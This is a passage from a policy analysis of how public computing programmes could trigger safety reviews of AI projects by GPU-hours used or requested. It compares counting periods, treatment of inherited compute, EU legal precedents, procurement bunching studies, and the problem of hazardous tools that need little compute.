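A public programme could borrow these counting rules, but it would need its own threshold. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an A100 GPU has a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and runs at half that speed, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour. If the lab used A100s, its 130,000 GPU-hours would come to 7 × 10²² FLOP. It would need about 18.5 million GPU-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

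The lab's model is even below 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. An earlier draft used examples below that level, but the Commission decided these were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent what the Act should cover. A safety check on a public cluster would target research models of that kind.

The programme also needs some way to check what a PI reports. GPU records can't show which technique used the compute, as Erben and colleagues note, so they suggest comparing the records with a second estimate:

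Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If the lab's model has 7 billion parameters and has trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 7 × 10²² from the GPU records. If Mora and Lind reported only 400 billion tokens, the formula would give 1.7 × 10²², and a reviewer could ask what the other GPU-hours were for. Small gaps wouldn't mean much, since the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

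### Projects that start from published weights

A project can also start from a model that someone else has published. The programme then has to decide whether to include the compute used to develop that model in the project's total, even though all of it may have run on machines outside the programme.

A later training stage can take far less compute than training the original model. Erben and colleagues describe one stage in the development of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 900 A100 GPU-hours under the Commission's assumptions. Training the original model had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 70 million GPU-hours.

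The reasons for counting only the project's own compute are largely practical. If the programme added inherited compute, every project that fine-tuned a large open model, even a student's class exercise, would exceed the threshold with its first job, and reviewers would have far too many harmless cases to read. Many developers don't report their training compute, so the inherited figure would often be a guess. Refusing the project would also achieve little if the danger lay in the original model, because anyone can already download it.

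The argument for adding inherited compute is that a project's own GPU-hours could greatly understate the capability of the model it produces. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and a lightly tuned version of a huge model may be far more capable than anything a university could train from scratch. A little extra training can also improve a model substantially. In one case that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning with about 2 percent of a small model's original compute raised its score on a maths test from 45 to 68 percent.

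A strict own-compute rule would also create a loophole. If Mora published her weights before Lind took over, Lind could say she was starting from an open model, and the count would go back to zero. The programme can close the loophole by counting all training on its own machines, even if the weights have since become public.

The one-third rule fits this purpose badly. For an open model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a third of the original compute is about 440,000 A100 GPU-hours, more than four times the lab's threshold. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, it is about 3,700. A cluster operator that used the rule would review people who adapted weak models and ignore most of those who adapted strong ones. The Commission chose a relative limit to decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties, and it wanted to treat models of different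 sizes equally, whereas a programme with few reviewers aims to treat them differently.

Keeping the two figures separate would probably be better. Compute on the programme's machines would count towards the threshold, and the request form would ask which model the project starts from. Projects that start from the most capable open models could have a lower threshold, perhaps 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 100,000. Even the lower threshold would miss a 900-hour stage like Tülu's. To catch a harmful project of that size, the programme would have to ask what the project is for.

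### A precedent from Irish peat bogs

Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem. EU countries must assess the environmental effects of certain projects before they go ahead, but Ireland had exempted some types of project below a set size. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in Commission v Ireland, case C-392/96, concerned these thresholds for peat extraction, new forestry and land reclamation, and the conversion of uncultivated land to intensive farming.

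The European Commission complained that Ireland had ignored the damage projects cause over time and the combined effect of neighbouring small projects, according to The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment*. The Commission also argued that no peat project had ever been assessed, although the bogs were still shrinking, according to Green News' *Commission tackles Ireland on peat extraction problems*.

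The court found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion to set thresholds. According to the trade publication edie's summary, size thresholds ignored cumulative effects and would let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects into smaller sections. The court also objected to judging projects by size alone, since even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place.

The ruling supports adding up the parts of a divided project, and like a cumulative trigger, it doesn't require proof that anyone divided the project on purpose. But it has no legal force over computing grants, and the comparison is weaker for separate projects. Peat cuttings on the same bog damage the same habitat even if their owners have never met, whereas two 60,000 GPU-hour projects on the same cluster don't produce a more dangerous model unless one builds on the other. For example, the effects of Mora's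 simulations and her language model don't combine, even though the two projects share a machine and a PI.

Ireland's later experience shows that such rules can be hard to enforce. According to a statement to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (2005), the Commission asked the court in 2003 to fine Ireland €21,600 a day for failing to comply. New rules in 2005 generally exempted peat extraction only below 10 hectares. Yet the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking Ireland back to court because significant peat cutting continues without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. Enforcement is easier for a computing centre because its scheduler can record every job, whereas peat cutting has to be checked on site.

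A cumulative count would answer the court's objection about splitting but not its objection to relying on size, because a small project to design toxic molecules would still go unreviewed.

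## Over what period should compute be counted?

After deciding whose jobs to add together, a programme has to decide how far back to count them. If Mora's hours had no longer counted by the time Lind took over, their model's total would have been only 70,000 GPU-hours, well below the threshold.

A programme can count compute over one allocation period (usually a year), a rolling period such as the last three years, or the project's whole life. It can also keep a decaying total, in which use counts for less as it ages.

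### What each period leaves out

| Counting period | What drops out | Who tends to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One allocation period | Everything before the latest renewal | Groups that do a lot of work in one year |
| Rolling three years | Anything older than three years | Groups with heavy use for a year or more |
| Decaying total | A growing share of all past use | Groups with heavy recent use |
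| Whole life | Nothing | Heavy users, and modest groups that have run for a long time |

A count that restarts with each allocation is the easiest to explain, but it can split one burst of work between two counts. If a group uses 60,000 GPU-hours in the last two months of one allocation and 60,000 in the first two months of the next, it uses 120,000 in four months, but neither count goes above 60,000.

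A rolling count has no restart date, so it would catch this group. A group could still get around it by waiting. Suppose a group trains a model for 90,000 GPU-hours, leaves it alone for three years, and then trains it for another 90,000. The rolling total never passes 90,000, but the model has had 180,000 GPU-hours of training, because its saved weights keep the results of the first run.

Schedulers already keep decaying totals, though usually with half-lives too short for this purpose. With a half-life of two years and steady use, a project's total would level off at about 2.9 years' worth of hours, so it would behave much like a three-year rolling count without the sudden drop when old hours expire. However, PIs would struggle to check the total, because hours from eighteen months ago, for example, would count at 59 percent.

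A lifetime count includes all the compute a project has ever used, so a PI can't stay under the threshold by waiting for earlier use to drop out of the count. It also catches groups that are unusual only in how long they have been running. A group that used 5,000 GPU-hours a year would reach a threshold of 100,000 GPU-hours after twenty years.

### An invented portfolio of 1,000 projects

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 projects that all start on the same day and use compute at a steady rate. The 900 small projects use 5,000 GPU-hours a year each, the 90 mid-sized ones use 30,000 each, and the 10 large ones use 150,000 each. The threshold is 100,000 GPU-hours. These figures are invented. The table gives each project's total at the end of year four.

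| Counting period | Small project | Mid-sized project | Large project | Projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 10 |
| Rolling three years | 15,000 | 90,000 | 450,000 | 10 |
| Decaying, two-year half-life | 10,800 | 64,900 | 324,600 | 10 |
| Whole life | 20,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 | 100 |

All four counts flag the 10 large projects within the first year. Only the lifetime count flags the 90 mid-sized ones, after three years and four months. Together the mid-sized projects use 2.7 million GPU-hours a year, nearly twice as much as the large ones.

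Whether a mid-sized group should get a fuller review depends on how it has used its compute. If the group has spent four years improving one model, that model has had 120,000 GPU-hours of training without a fuller review. If the group has run a new set of climate simulations each year, the total only combines the hours from separate sets of simulations.

The rolling count triggers a review sooner when a project grows. If a mid-sized project goes from 30,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours a year, its three-year total rises from 90,000 to 100,000 over the next twelve months, and the programme reviews it. The decaying total would start from its long-run level of about 86,600 and take some 22 months to reach 100,000, while a yearly count would never trigger a review.

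These results depend heavily on the threshold. If it were 80,000 GPU-hours instead of 100,000, the rolling count would flag 100 projects, because every mid-sized project would cross it after two years and eight months. The yearly count would still flag 10. In a real programme, mid-sized projects would not all total 90,000, so the number flagged would change more gradually. But a programme with many regular users just below its threshold could greatly increase its reviewers' work by lowering it slightly, so it should check how its own projects' totals are distributed before choosing a threshold.

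The right period also depends on whether a programme counts compute by model, project or PI. If it counts by model, it has little reason to drop old hours, since the model still benefits from them. Counting by project or PI includes finished and abandoned work, so a rolling period of about three years seems a fair compromise.

### Old GPU-hours and new ones

A count that covers several years adds up hours from different GPUs, and an hour on a newer GPU does more work. Canada's national clusters count an H100 as about three A100s. If a mid-sized project moved from A100s to H100s and still used 30,000 GPU-hours a year, it would do about three times as much computing, but its total GPU-hours would grow no faster than before. The ledger should therefore convert all hours to one type of GPU. The project would then use about 91,500 A100-hours a year and add 100,000 to its total in 13 months.

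An ordinary project's converted GPU-hours grow as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If each mid-sized project spent the same amount every year, its converted use would rise from 30,000 GPU-hours to 39,000 and then 50,700, for a three-year total of 119,700. The rolling count would then flag all 90 mid-sized projects.

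Better training methods have a different effect, because they reduce the compute a group needs to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by placing 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability is *k* × log(training compute) + *b*, where *b* rises as methods improve. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by this factor:

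exp(yearly rise in *b* ÷ *k*) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. To measure it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but used the same methods and data, and they had only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The families gave factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was 1 (no improvement) to 50. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, the central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

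*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 times a year, but nearly three-quarters of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from a single design change, the switch to the transformer that today's language models use. The size of the gain also depended on how much compute a model used, whereas Ho and colleagues had to assume that it didn't. The 3,360 figure is for models trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 24,000 A100 GPU-hours under the European Commission's assumptions, an amount that a project on a public cluster could easily use.

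| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What 100,000 GPU-hours of training would take two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate in Ho and colleagues | 100,000 |
| 2.3 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, spread evenly | About 19,700 |
| 3 times | Earlier estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | About 11,100 |
| 6 times | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | About 2,800 |
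| 50 times | Highest estimate in Ho and colleagues | 40 |

In principle, a programme could give newer hours more weight to reflect better methods. If methods improved threefold each year, a small project in the invented portfolio would count 5,000 GPU-hours in its first year, 15,000 in its second, 45,000 in its third and 135,000 in its fourth. All 1,000 projects would cross the lifetime threshold by the end of year four, compared with only 100 if methods didn't improve. No programme could plan its reviews around a number this uncertain, so it makes more sense to adjust the count for hardware but not for methods, and to reconsider the threshold every year.

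It is unclear whether the threshold should then rise or fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that detecting training to a given level of capability will require monitoring more and more compute, which for a public cluster means a lower threshold. Heim and Anderljung's threshold would instead have risen with the compute behind leading models, which makes sense if the concern is models close to the state of the art. If the concern is a particular ability, such as designing a toxic molecule, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, however far ahead the leading companies are. Particular abilities are probably the greater concern for a programme that screens for misuse.

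### Two EU laws that faced the same choice

EU governments normally have to notify the European Commission before they subsidise a company, but small subsidies are exempt. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2831* (2023) allows a company to receive up to €300,000 from one member state under this exemption over a rolling three-year period. Before making a new grant, officials add it to everything the company received in the previous three years. If the total is over the ceiling, none of the new grant is exempt.

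This is a projected-total trigger, though it counts awards rather than consumption. Aid counts from the day the company gains a legal right to it, whenever the money arrives. The exemption also has a weakness common to rolling counts, which is that a company can lower its total by delaying a new grant until an old one drops out. If a company received €120,000 in March 2024 and €100,000 in February 2025, another €100,000 in January 2027 would bring its total to €320,000. If it waited until April 2027 for the third grant, the March 2024 grant would no longer count and the total would be €200,000.

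The previous rule allowed €200,000 of aid over three fiscal years, according to the European Commission's training slides, *De Minimis Aid*. Under that rule, a grant made on the last day of a fiscal year could stop counting toward the ceiling little more than two years later. The change to a rolling period fixed this. The Commission raised the ceiling mainly to reflect inflation over the decade since the old regulation took effect. A compute threshold would need adjusting much more often.

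The regulation also required each country, from 1 January 2026, to have a central register of small grants and to keep the records for ten years. Until the register covers three years, officials must ask each company to declare its earlier aid. A compute programme with a new ledger could similarly ask PIs about their past use until the ledger covered enough history.

Procurement law has a similar problem with contracts that grow after a company wins them. Article 72 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out when a public authority can change a contract without holding a new competition, and it provides two ways of counting successive changes.

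EU procurement rules count small changes to a contract together. An authority can make them freely as long as their "net cumulative value" stays below both the value at which the rules apply and 10 percent of the original contract for goods and services, or 15 percent for construction. With a €1 million service contract, the authority could add €40,000 twice, but a third €40,000 would bring the total to 12 percent. Because the count is net, a cut makes room for a later increase. De Bandt's *Clarifications from the CJEU about the notion "modification of contracts"* describes an Austrian authority that cut a contract by cancelling part of the electrical work on a school campus after a fire.

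Larger changes are each limited to 50 percent of the value of the original contract. An authority can make such a change if it couldn't have foreseen the need, or if the original contractor has to do extra work because switching would be impractical and costly. Three changes of €450,000 would each be within the limit and would take the €1 million contract to €2.35 million. The limit presumably applies to each change separately because unforeseen needs can arise more than once. The directive forbids authorities from using a series of changes to get around the rules, but someone would have to show that this was the aim.

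Supplements to a compute project often resemble these larger changes, because nobody can predict how well a pilot will work. In the earlier example of a project that reached 180,000 GPU-hours, each supplement was half of the award it followed, so a 50 percent limit would have allowed it. The 10 percent rule would have allowed less than 6,000 GPU-hours in supplements on each award of 60,000. Both rules restart with a new contract, much as ACCESS's count restarts with a new funding award.

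### How public buyers respond to thresholds

Economists have studied procurement thresholds closely because officials usually estimate a contract's value themselves, much as a PI decides how much compute to request. If officials lower their estimates to avoid a stricter procedure, contracts pile up just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

Colombia is a good place to measure how purchases bunch just below procurement thresholds, because each public body has its own thresholds, which depend on its budget and change every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) compared the values of about 512,000 purchases between 2015 and 2026 with the smooth pattern expected if thresholds had no effect. They found 49,631 extra purchases within 5 percent below the threshold for the simplest procedure, or 86 percent of all purchases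 in that range. Below the threshold for a full open tender, they found 3,157 extra purchases, or 63 percent. The bunching disappeared when they repeated the test at the previous year's thresholds, so a preference for round numbers can't explain most of it.

Colombian law lets officials add up to 50 percent to a contract after awarding it, and 46.2 percent of the contracts bunched below the tender threshold later grew past it. This is the clearest evidence for counting supplements together with the original award, although some contracts may have grown for good reasons.

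Officials can get below a threshold by shrinking one purchase or by splitting it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño checked for splitting by looking for similar purchases by the same body within 45 days, and found splitting explained little of the bunching at the lower threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied about 120,000 contracts from Colombia's national bodies. They also found mostly shrinking at the lower threshold, but splitting seemed more common at the higher one. They suggest splitting a small purchase isn't worth the extra paperwork. For a compute programme, this would mean a high threshold encourages splitting more than a low one does.

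Officials also respond to dates, which matters for any count that restarts. For about four months before a presidential election, Colombia bans most direct contracts, which officials award without competition. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that officials signed about three times as many of these contracts as usual in the two weeks before the ban. Ivars and Olave Cruz found that bunching at the lower threshold was nearly twice as common in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, probably because officials wanted to use up their budgets. If a compute count restarted every January, PIs close to the threshold would have a similar reason to delay their largest jobs until the new year.

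Some public bodies in other countries also bunch contracts below thresholds, but not all do. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, examined 35,100 Italian public works contracts from 2000 to 2005. They found about 88 percent more contracts than expected just below a €200,000 threshold and 124 percent more below a €300,000 threshold. The excess came from bodies with appointed heads, while elected local governments showed no clear bunching. In Colombia, local bodies under elected mayors and governors bunched more than national ones at the lower threshold. Paltseva and Spagnolo, in *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement*, report that only certain types of Swedish authority bunched below the EU threshold.

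Studies disagree about how much harm this does. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that manipulated Czech contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. In Colombia, contracts bunched just below the tender threshold attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it. In Italy, Coviello and colleagues found that manipulation led to shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, apparently because officials used their freedom to choose reliable firms.

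All of these thresholds apply to the value of a single contract, so the studies can't show how people would respond to a cumulative count. But a programme that already reviews requests by size could run the same test on its own records. If far more requests came in at 95,000 to 99,999 GPU-hours than just above 100,000, PIs would probably be choosing amounts to stay below the threshold. If the programme later removed the threshold, it could confirm the cause by checking whether the bunching disappeared. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching at the old value of a Chilean threshold after Chile abolished it in 2024.

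## Which trigger works better, and at what cost?

A request-based trigger starts a review early but misses projects that grow in steps. A cumulative trigger catches those projects, but often only after they have used most of the compute. A projected-total trigger, which adds past use to each new request, largely avoids both problems if the programme also monitors for compute used without a request. None of the three would catch dangerous work that needs very little compute.

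### Judging the request

The main advantage of request-based review is that it happens before a project uses the compute. A reviewer can refuse a request or ask for changes when the group has only put time into an application. The reviewer also has a written plan to judge, and couldn't tell from a total of 100,000 GPU-hours what a group will do next.

This kind of review is easy to add, because programmes already have forms, reviewers and meeting dates. PIs can also plan for it. Someone who requests 120,000 GPU-hours when the threshold is 100,000 knows immediately that a review is coming. Under a cumulative trigger, the same PI might reach the threshold a week before a conference deadline.

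The size of a large award also predicts its use well. In the US records that Simakov and colleagues studied, researchers used about 94 percent of the compute in the two main categories of large research award, compared with 67 percent for startup awards. The largest 5 percent of allocations, 662 over five and a half years, made up 69 percent of all the core-hours awarded. A panel could therefore have covered most of the awarded compute by reading about 120 requests a year.

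The best objection is that the PI chooses the size of each request. The ACCESS group that could receive 9 million credits in six equal instalments would never set off a threshold of 2 million, because each instalment would be 1.5 million. An award can also grow without a new request. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) quotes a scientist who asked for 15 million hours, received 12 million, and ended up with 15 million after staff redistributed other projects' unused time. This only restored the original request, but another heavy user could presumably end the year with more than they requested.

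### Judging what a project has used

A cumulative trigger works no matter how the PI divides the requests. It counts overuse and jobs run on idle machines, but not unused awards. Excluding unused awards matters mostly for small projects. More than a third of the allocations that Simakov and colleagues studied went unused, yet researchers used 89 percent of the core-hours awarded.

A threshold on consumption is also harder to get around than one on requests. A PI may be able to stay under a request-based threshold by splitting a request across two applications, without using any less compute. A PI who trains less to stay under a cumulative consumption threshold probably gives up some capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that a developer who cuts training compute while keeping the same methods generally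 ends up with a less capable model.

A later review also gives reviewers more to examine. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, so the reviewer of a request can examine only a plan. By 100,000 GPU-hours, there may be a model to test.

A cumulative trigger may fire too late to prevent anything. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 GPU-hours and a group has used 40,000 on small experiments. It receives a supplement of 75,000 and spends all of it on one training run on 256 GPUs, which takes just over twelve days. The trigger fires on the tenth day, when the run is 80 percent complete. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold don't help much, because they arrive 39 hours after training starts and on the seventh day. Checking queued jobs would give notice before the run, but only for as long as the job waits in the queue.

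### When does a developer know how much compute it will use?

The EU's AI Act has a similar timing problem. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues therefore had to work out when a developer knows that a model will reach the threshold. They describe six points in a model's development, and the last column here adds the nearest step in a research allocation.

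| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | For and against notifying then | Nearest allocation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, maximum compute available | Most time to prepare, but very high uncertainty | First request, if decisions are slow |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough model size, amount of data, preliminary plan | Early notice with basic details, but estimates still quite uncertain | First request, if decisions are quick |
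| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Estimates rest on data, but the method may still change | Pilot runs |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed machines | Confident estimates before the main expense, but little time for review | Supplement or upgrade after a pilot |
| Training start | First day of training | First measurements of actual use | Direct measurement, but late for prevention | The job starts |
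| Training completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute use | Perfect accuracy, but too late for prevention | The job ends |

Erben and colleagues prefer notification when the developer commits its resources. Estimates become more certain as development goes on, but the chance to prevent harm shrinks. When the developer commits its resources, it has a reliable estimate and hasn't yet used most of the compute.

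They would ask the developer for the number of GPUs in each phase, the expected efficiency, the shortest and longest likely durations, and the method behind the estimate. A PI could probably fit this on a page. If the group in the example expected its run to take 10 to 15 days on 256 GPUs, it would use 61,440 to 92,160 GPU-hours. With the 40,000 already used, even the shortest run would take the project over the threshold.

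The timings apply to companies that train the largest models. A research group might go from an idea to a training run in a week, so for such a group the order of the points matters more than the number of days between them.

Even so, the table shows a weakness in reviewing only the first request. A PI applies for a Maximize project months before the machine time starts, when the group may not have settled on a design, so the group may not carry out the plan the panel approves. By the time the PI requests a supplement or upgrade, the group has usually finished a pilot and can estimate its needs from measurements. This is close to the moment Erben and colleagues prefer, yet supplements tend to get the lightest review.

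Some models have no single moment of commitment, because their developers keep updating them. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer give notice when it commits to training that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set time. If several developers train a model in turn, notice would be due once the original and added compute together seem reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. Both rules work like a projected-total trigger. A group that retrains a weather model every month could submit an estimate of its compute for the coming year each time it renews its project.

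### Does a projected total solve the timing problem?

In the example, the supplement request brings the projected total to 115,000 GPU-hours. The programme can review the project before the run starts, even though neither the request nor the past use reaches the threshold on its own.

This works reliably only if the programme also counts compute that the project has received but not yet used. A fuller review would start when

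*C* + *B* + *r* ≥ *T*

where *C* is the compute used so far, *B* is the unspent balance, *r* is the new request and *T* is the threshold. If the programme approves the request, *C* + *B* + *r* is the most the project can use before its next request, provided it stays within its awards. A project whose sum is below *T* at every request can therefore reach *T* only with compute that it never asked for.

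A consumption alarm is then needed only for overuse, jobs on idle machines and hours that staff add unasked. The alarm would almost never go off at a centre that stops every job when the award runs out and adds no hours unasked, but it would go off more often at a centre like Argonne, which lets large jobs run past the award.

Counting unspent balances causes some false alarms, since a group may never use the hours. Simakov and colleagues' figures suggest this would be rare for large awards and more common for startup awards. The programme should remove hours from *B* when a project forfeits them.

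The combined rule still misses some things, such as a change of purpose after approval. If a reviewer approves a protein project for up to 200,000 GPU-hours and the group then trains something quite different, no trigger fires because the PI makes no new request. The programme could require a short notice before any single run above, say, 25,000 GPU-hours. This has partial precedents at CAIS, where staff approve jobs longer than 48 hours, and in ACCESS, where operators approve credit exchanges.

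The rule also misses work that a group splits among projects the programme hasn't linked, or moves to a commercial cloud. Nor does it cover a finished model run on another machine. A model can do more if its user uses more compute to run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ with enough extra compute when the model is run. Legal thresholds for training compute exclude this extra compute. A cluster's scheduler includes it, because it counts GPU-hours for both training and running models, but only for jobs on that cluster.

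### What would each rule cost?

| | Request-based | Cumulative | Projected total with alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer load | Lowest, on known dates | Depends on the counting period; cases arrive at any time | Highest, but mostly when requests arrive |
| Typical false alarm | A large award that the group doesn't use | Years of harmless simulations | Either |
| Interruption | Delays the start | Can hold up work in progress | Usually delays a supplement or renewal |
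| Data needed | A plan | A usage history | Both |
| Easiest way to avoid review | Divide the request | Move to another project or machine | Move to another project or machine |

The combined rule needs the most reviewers because it flags every project that either simpler trigger would flag, given the same threshold and counting period. ACCESS reported 99 volunteer reviewers and 10,962 active individuals in its first year, and in one later round reviewers already had 91 Maximize proposals to consider. In the invented portfolio of 1,000 projects, a lifetime count flagged 100 projects and a yearly count flagged 10. If each safety review took two working days, the lifetime count would require 200 days of work and the yearly count 20. The programme would probably have to hire someone to do 200 days of reviews.

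Many of the flagged projects would have nothing to do with AI. Simakov and colleagues found that molecular biosciences, physics and materials research accounted for half of all use. The most heavily used programs they could identify included molecular simulators and a weather model, and holders of the largest awards were especially likely to run such well-known programs. The data end in 2017, before the recent growth in AI work, but large simulation projects are still common. Asking first whether a project trains or adapts an AI model would remove most of these cases under any trigger.

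Small institutions may find reviews harder, since they often have no staff to help with paperwork. ACCESS says its lighter rules for small projects helped encourage people to apply. A long safety form could undo this, so most small requests should get only a question or two. A lifetime count could also treat small institutions unfairly. Two groups that do the same work could have very different totals, because a wealthy university can run some of its work on its own cluster, where the programme doesn't count it, while a small college may depend on the shared machine for everything.

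A cumulative or projected total also requires the programme to keep usage records for years, which a purely request-based rule does not. The loss of privacy is modest if the programme stores only GPU-hours. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries to a model affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs.

Any known threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) hypothesizes that precise, machine-readable rules make this easier, because a firm can find out with little effort how close to the limit it can go. It distinguishes clustering in the signal a regulator measures from clustering in what firms actually do. A PI can shrink a request without changing the research, so a cluster of requests at 99,000 GPU-hours would be weak evidence of how much compute the groups will use. If many projects stopped after consuming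 99,000 hours, they would really have used less on that machine, although some might have continued elsewhere. These hypotheses are about firms, and researchers may behave differently.

The same work predicts that firms will follow a limit when regulators move it, so changing the threshold each year wouldn't end the clustering. Reviewing a few randomly chosen projects below the threshold would make it less attractive to stop just short. It would also make sense for safety, because a project at 99,000 GPU-hours is hardly safer than one at 101,000. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp line.

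### Hazardous work that needs little compute

The most serious objection to all three triggers is that some dangerous AI work uses very little compute. The clearest examples come from biology. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, took 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰ (Rivera, 2025, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*). Rivera thinks designing new proteins could have the greater potential for harm.

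Under the European Commission's assumptions about A100 GPUs, AlphaFold 3 would have needed about 256,000 GPU-hours to train and RFDiffusion about 400. A group could train RFDiffusion on eight GPUs in roughly two days. A threshold of 100,000 GPU-hours would catch AlphaFold 3, but even a threshold of 1,000 would miss RFDiffusion.

A larger model isn't necessarily better in this field either. Rivera describes a public comparison of 72 models that predict the effects of mutations. A model with only a few parameters ranked tenth, ahead of some much larger ones. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks the risk of biological tools.

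*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) finds a similar problem with language, image and voice models. In results for more than 5,000 open language models, the model size needed for one level of performance fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the compute needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, basing the scale of each on a real case. Ten V100s, an older type of GPU, would have been enough for any of them. Running all ten for a month would take 7,200 GPU-hours.

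Lowering the threshold enough to catch the harmful campaigns would also flag a great deal of normal research. Puri also measured five ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction and speech transcription, and each needed more compute than any of the campaigns. One typical academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, and acknowledges that this isn't fully proven. If they are, the people behind such a campaign could buy a few second-hand GPUs and never apply to a public programme.

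Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a filter. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each link is imperfect. They conclude that crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination, which should generally decide what safeguards a model needs. They compare this to US ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues add that under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

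This is a good answer to anyone who thinks GPU-hours are supposed to measure danger, but a less convincing defence of a filter on a public cluster. Heim and Koessler wrote about large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and they list sparing academic researchers as one advantage of a high threshold. Most users of a public cluster are academic researchers, and specialised tools are among the main worries there. GovAI points out that a fairly large number of research groups produce biological tools, and some of them presumably use public machines. Being below the threshold should therefore not count as a sign that a project is safe.

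A programme needs a second route of its own. This could be a short question about hazardous uses on every request form, whatever the amount of compute. Rivera suggests something similar for federally funded research, with a review before the award if a project is likely to produce a model with dangerous capabilities. Few tests for such capabilities exist for biological tools, so for now a specialist would have to judge from the project plan. A dishonest PI could lie, but reviewers would still find honest researchers who hadn't thought about misuse.

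### Using the rules together

The case for combining the rules is that they fail in different situations. A question about purpose can flag a dangerous 400 GPU-hour project that is too small for any compute count to flag. A projected total flags a harmless pilot that has grown into something its first reviewer never considered, while the programme can still withhold the next award. A consumption alarm flags projects that use more compute than they were allocated.

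A programme that can make only one change should probably start with the projected total. This doesn't need a daily ledger, because staff can look up the project's past use and balance when a request arrives. The alarm can be added later, and matters most at centres that tolerate overuse. The question about purpose takes very little effort to ask, but someone qualified has to assess the answers.

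All of this rests on reasoning and invented examples, because no one seems to have published a trial of a cumulative or projected-total trigger for safety review, or applied the triggers to past allocation records to see which projects each would have flagged. Simakov and colleagues came closest, but they studied how well researchers used the machines, and their award statistics can't show how often several modest awards added up to a large project.

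Even a good retrospective count would not show how many of the flagged projects were dangerous, which is the most important number. Programmes haven't recorded this because their reviewers were judging merit and efficiency. If one flagged project in a thousand deserved restrictions, a programme that reviewed 100 flagged projects every four years would find one every 40 years on average.
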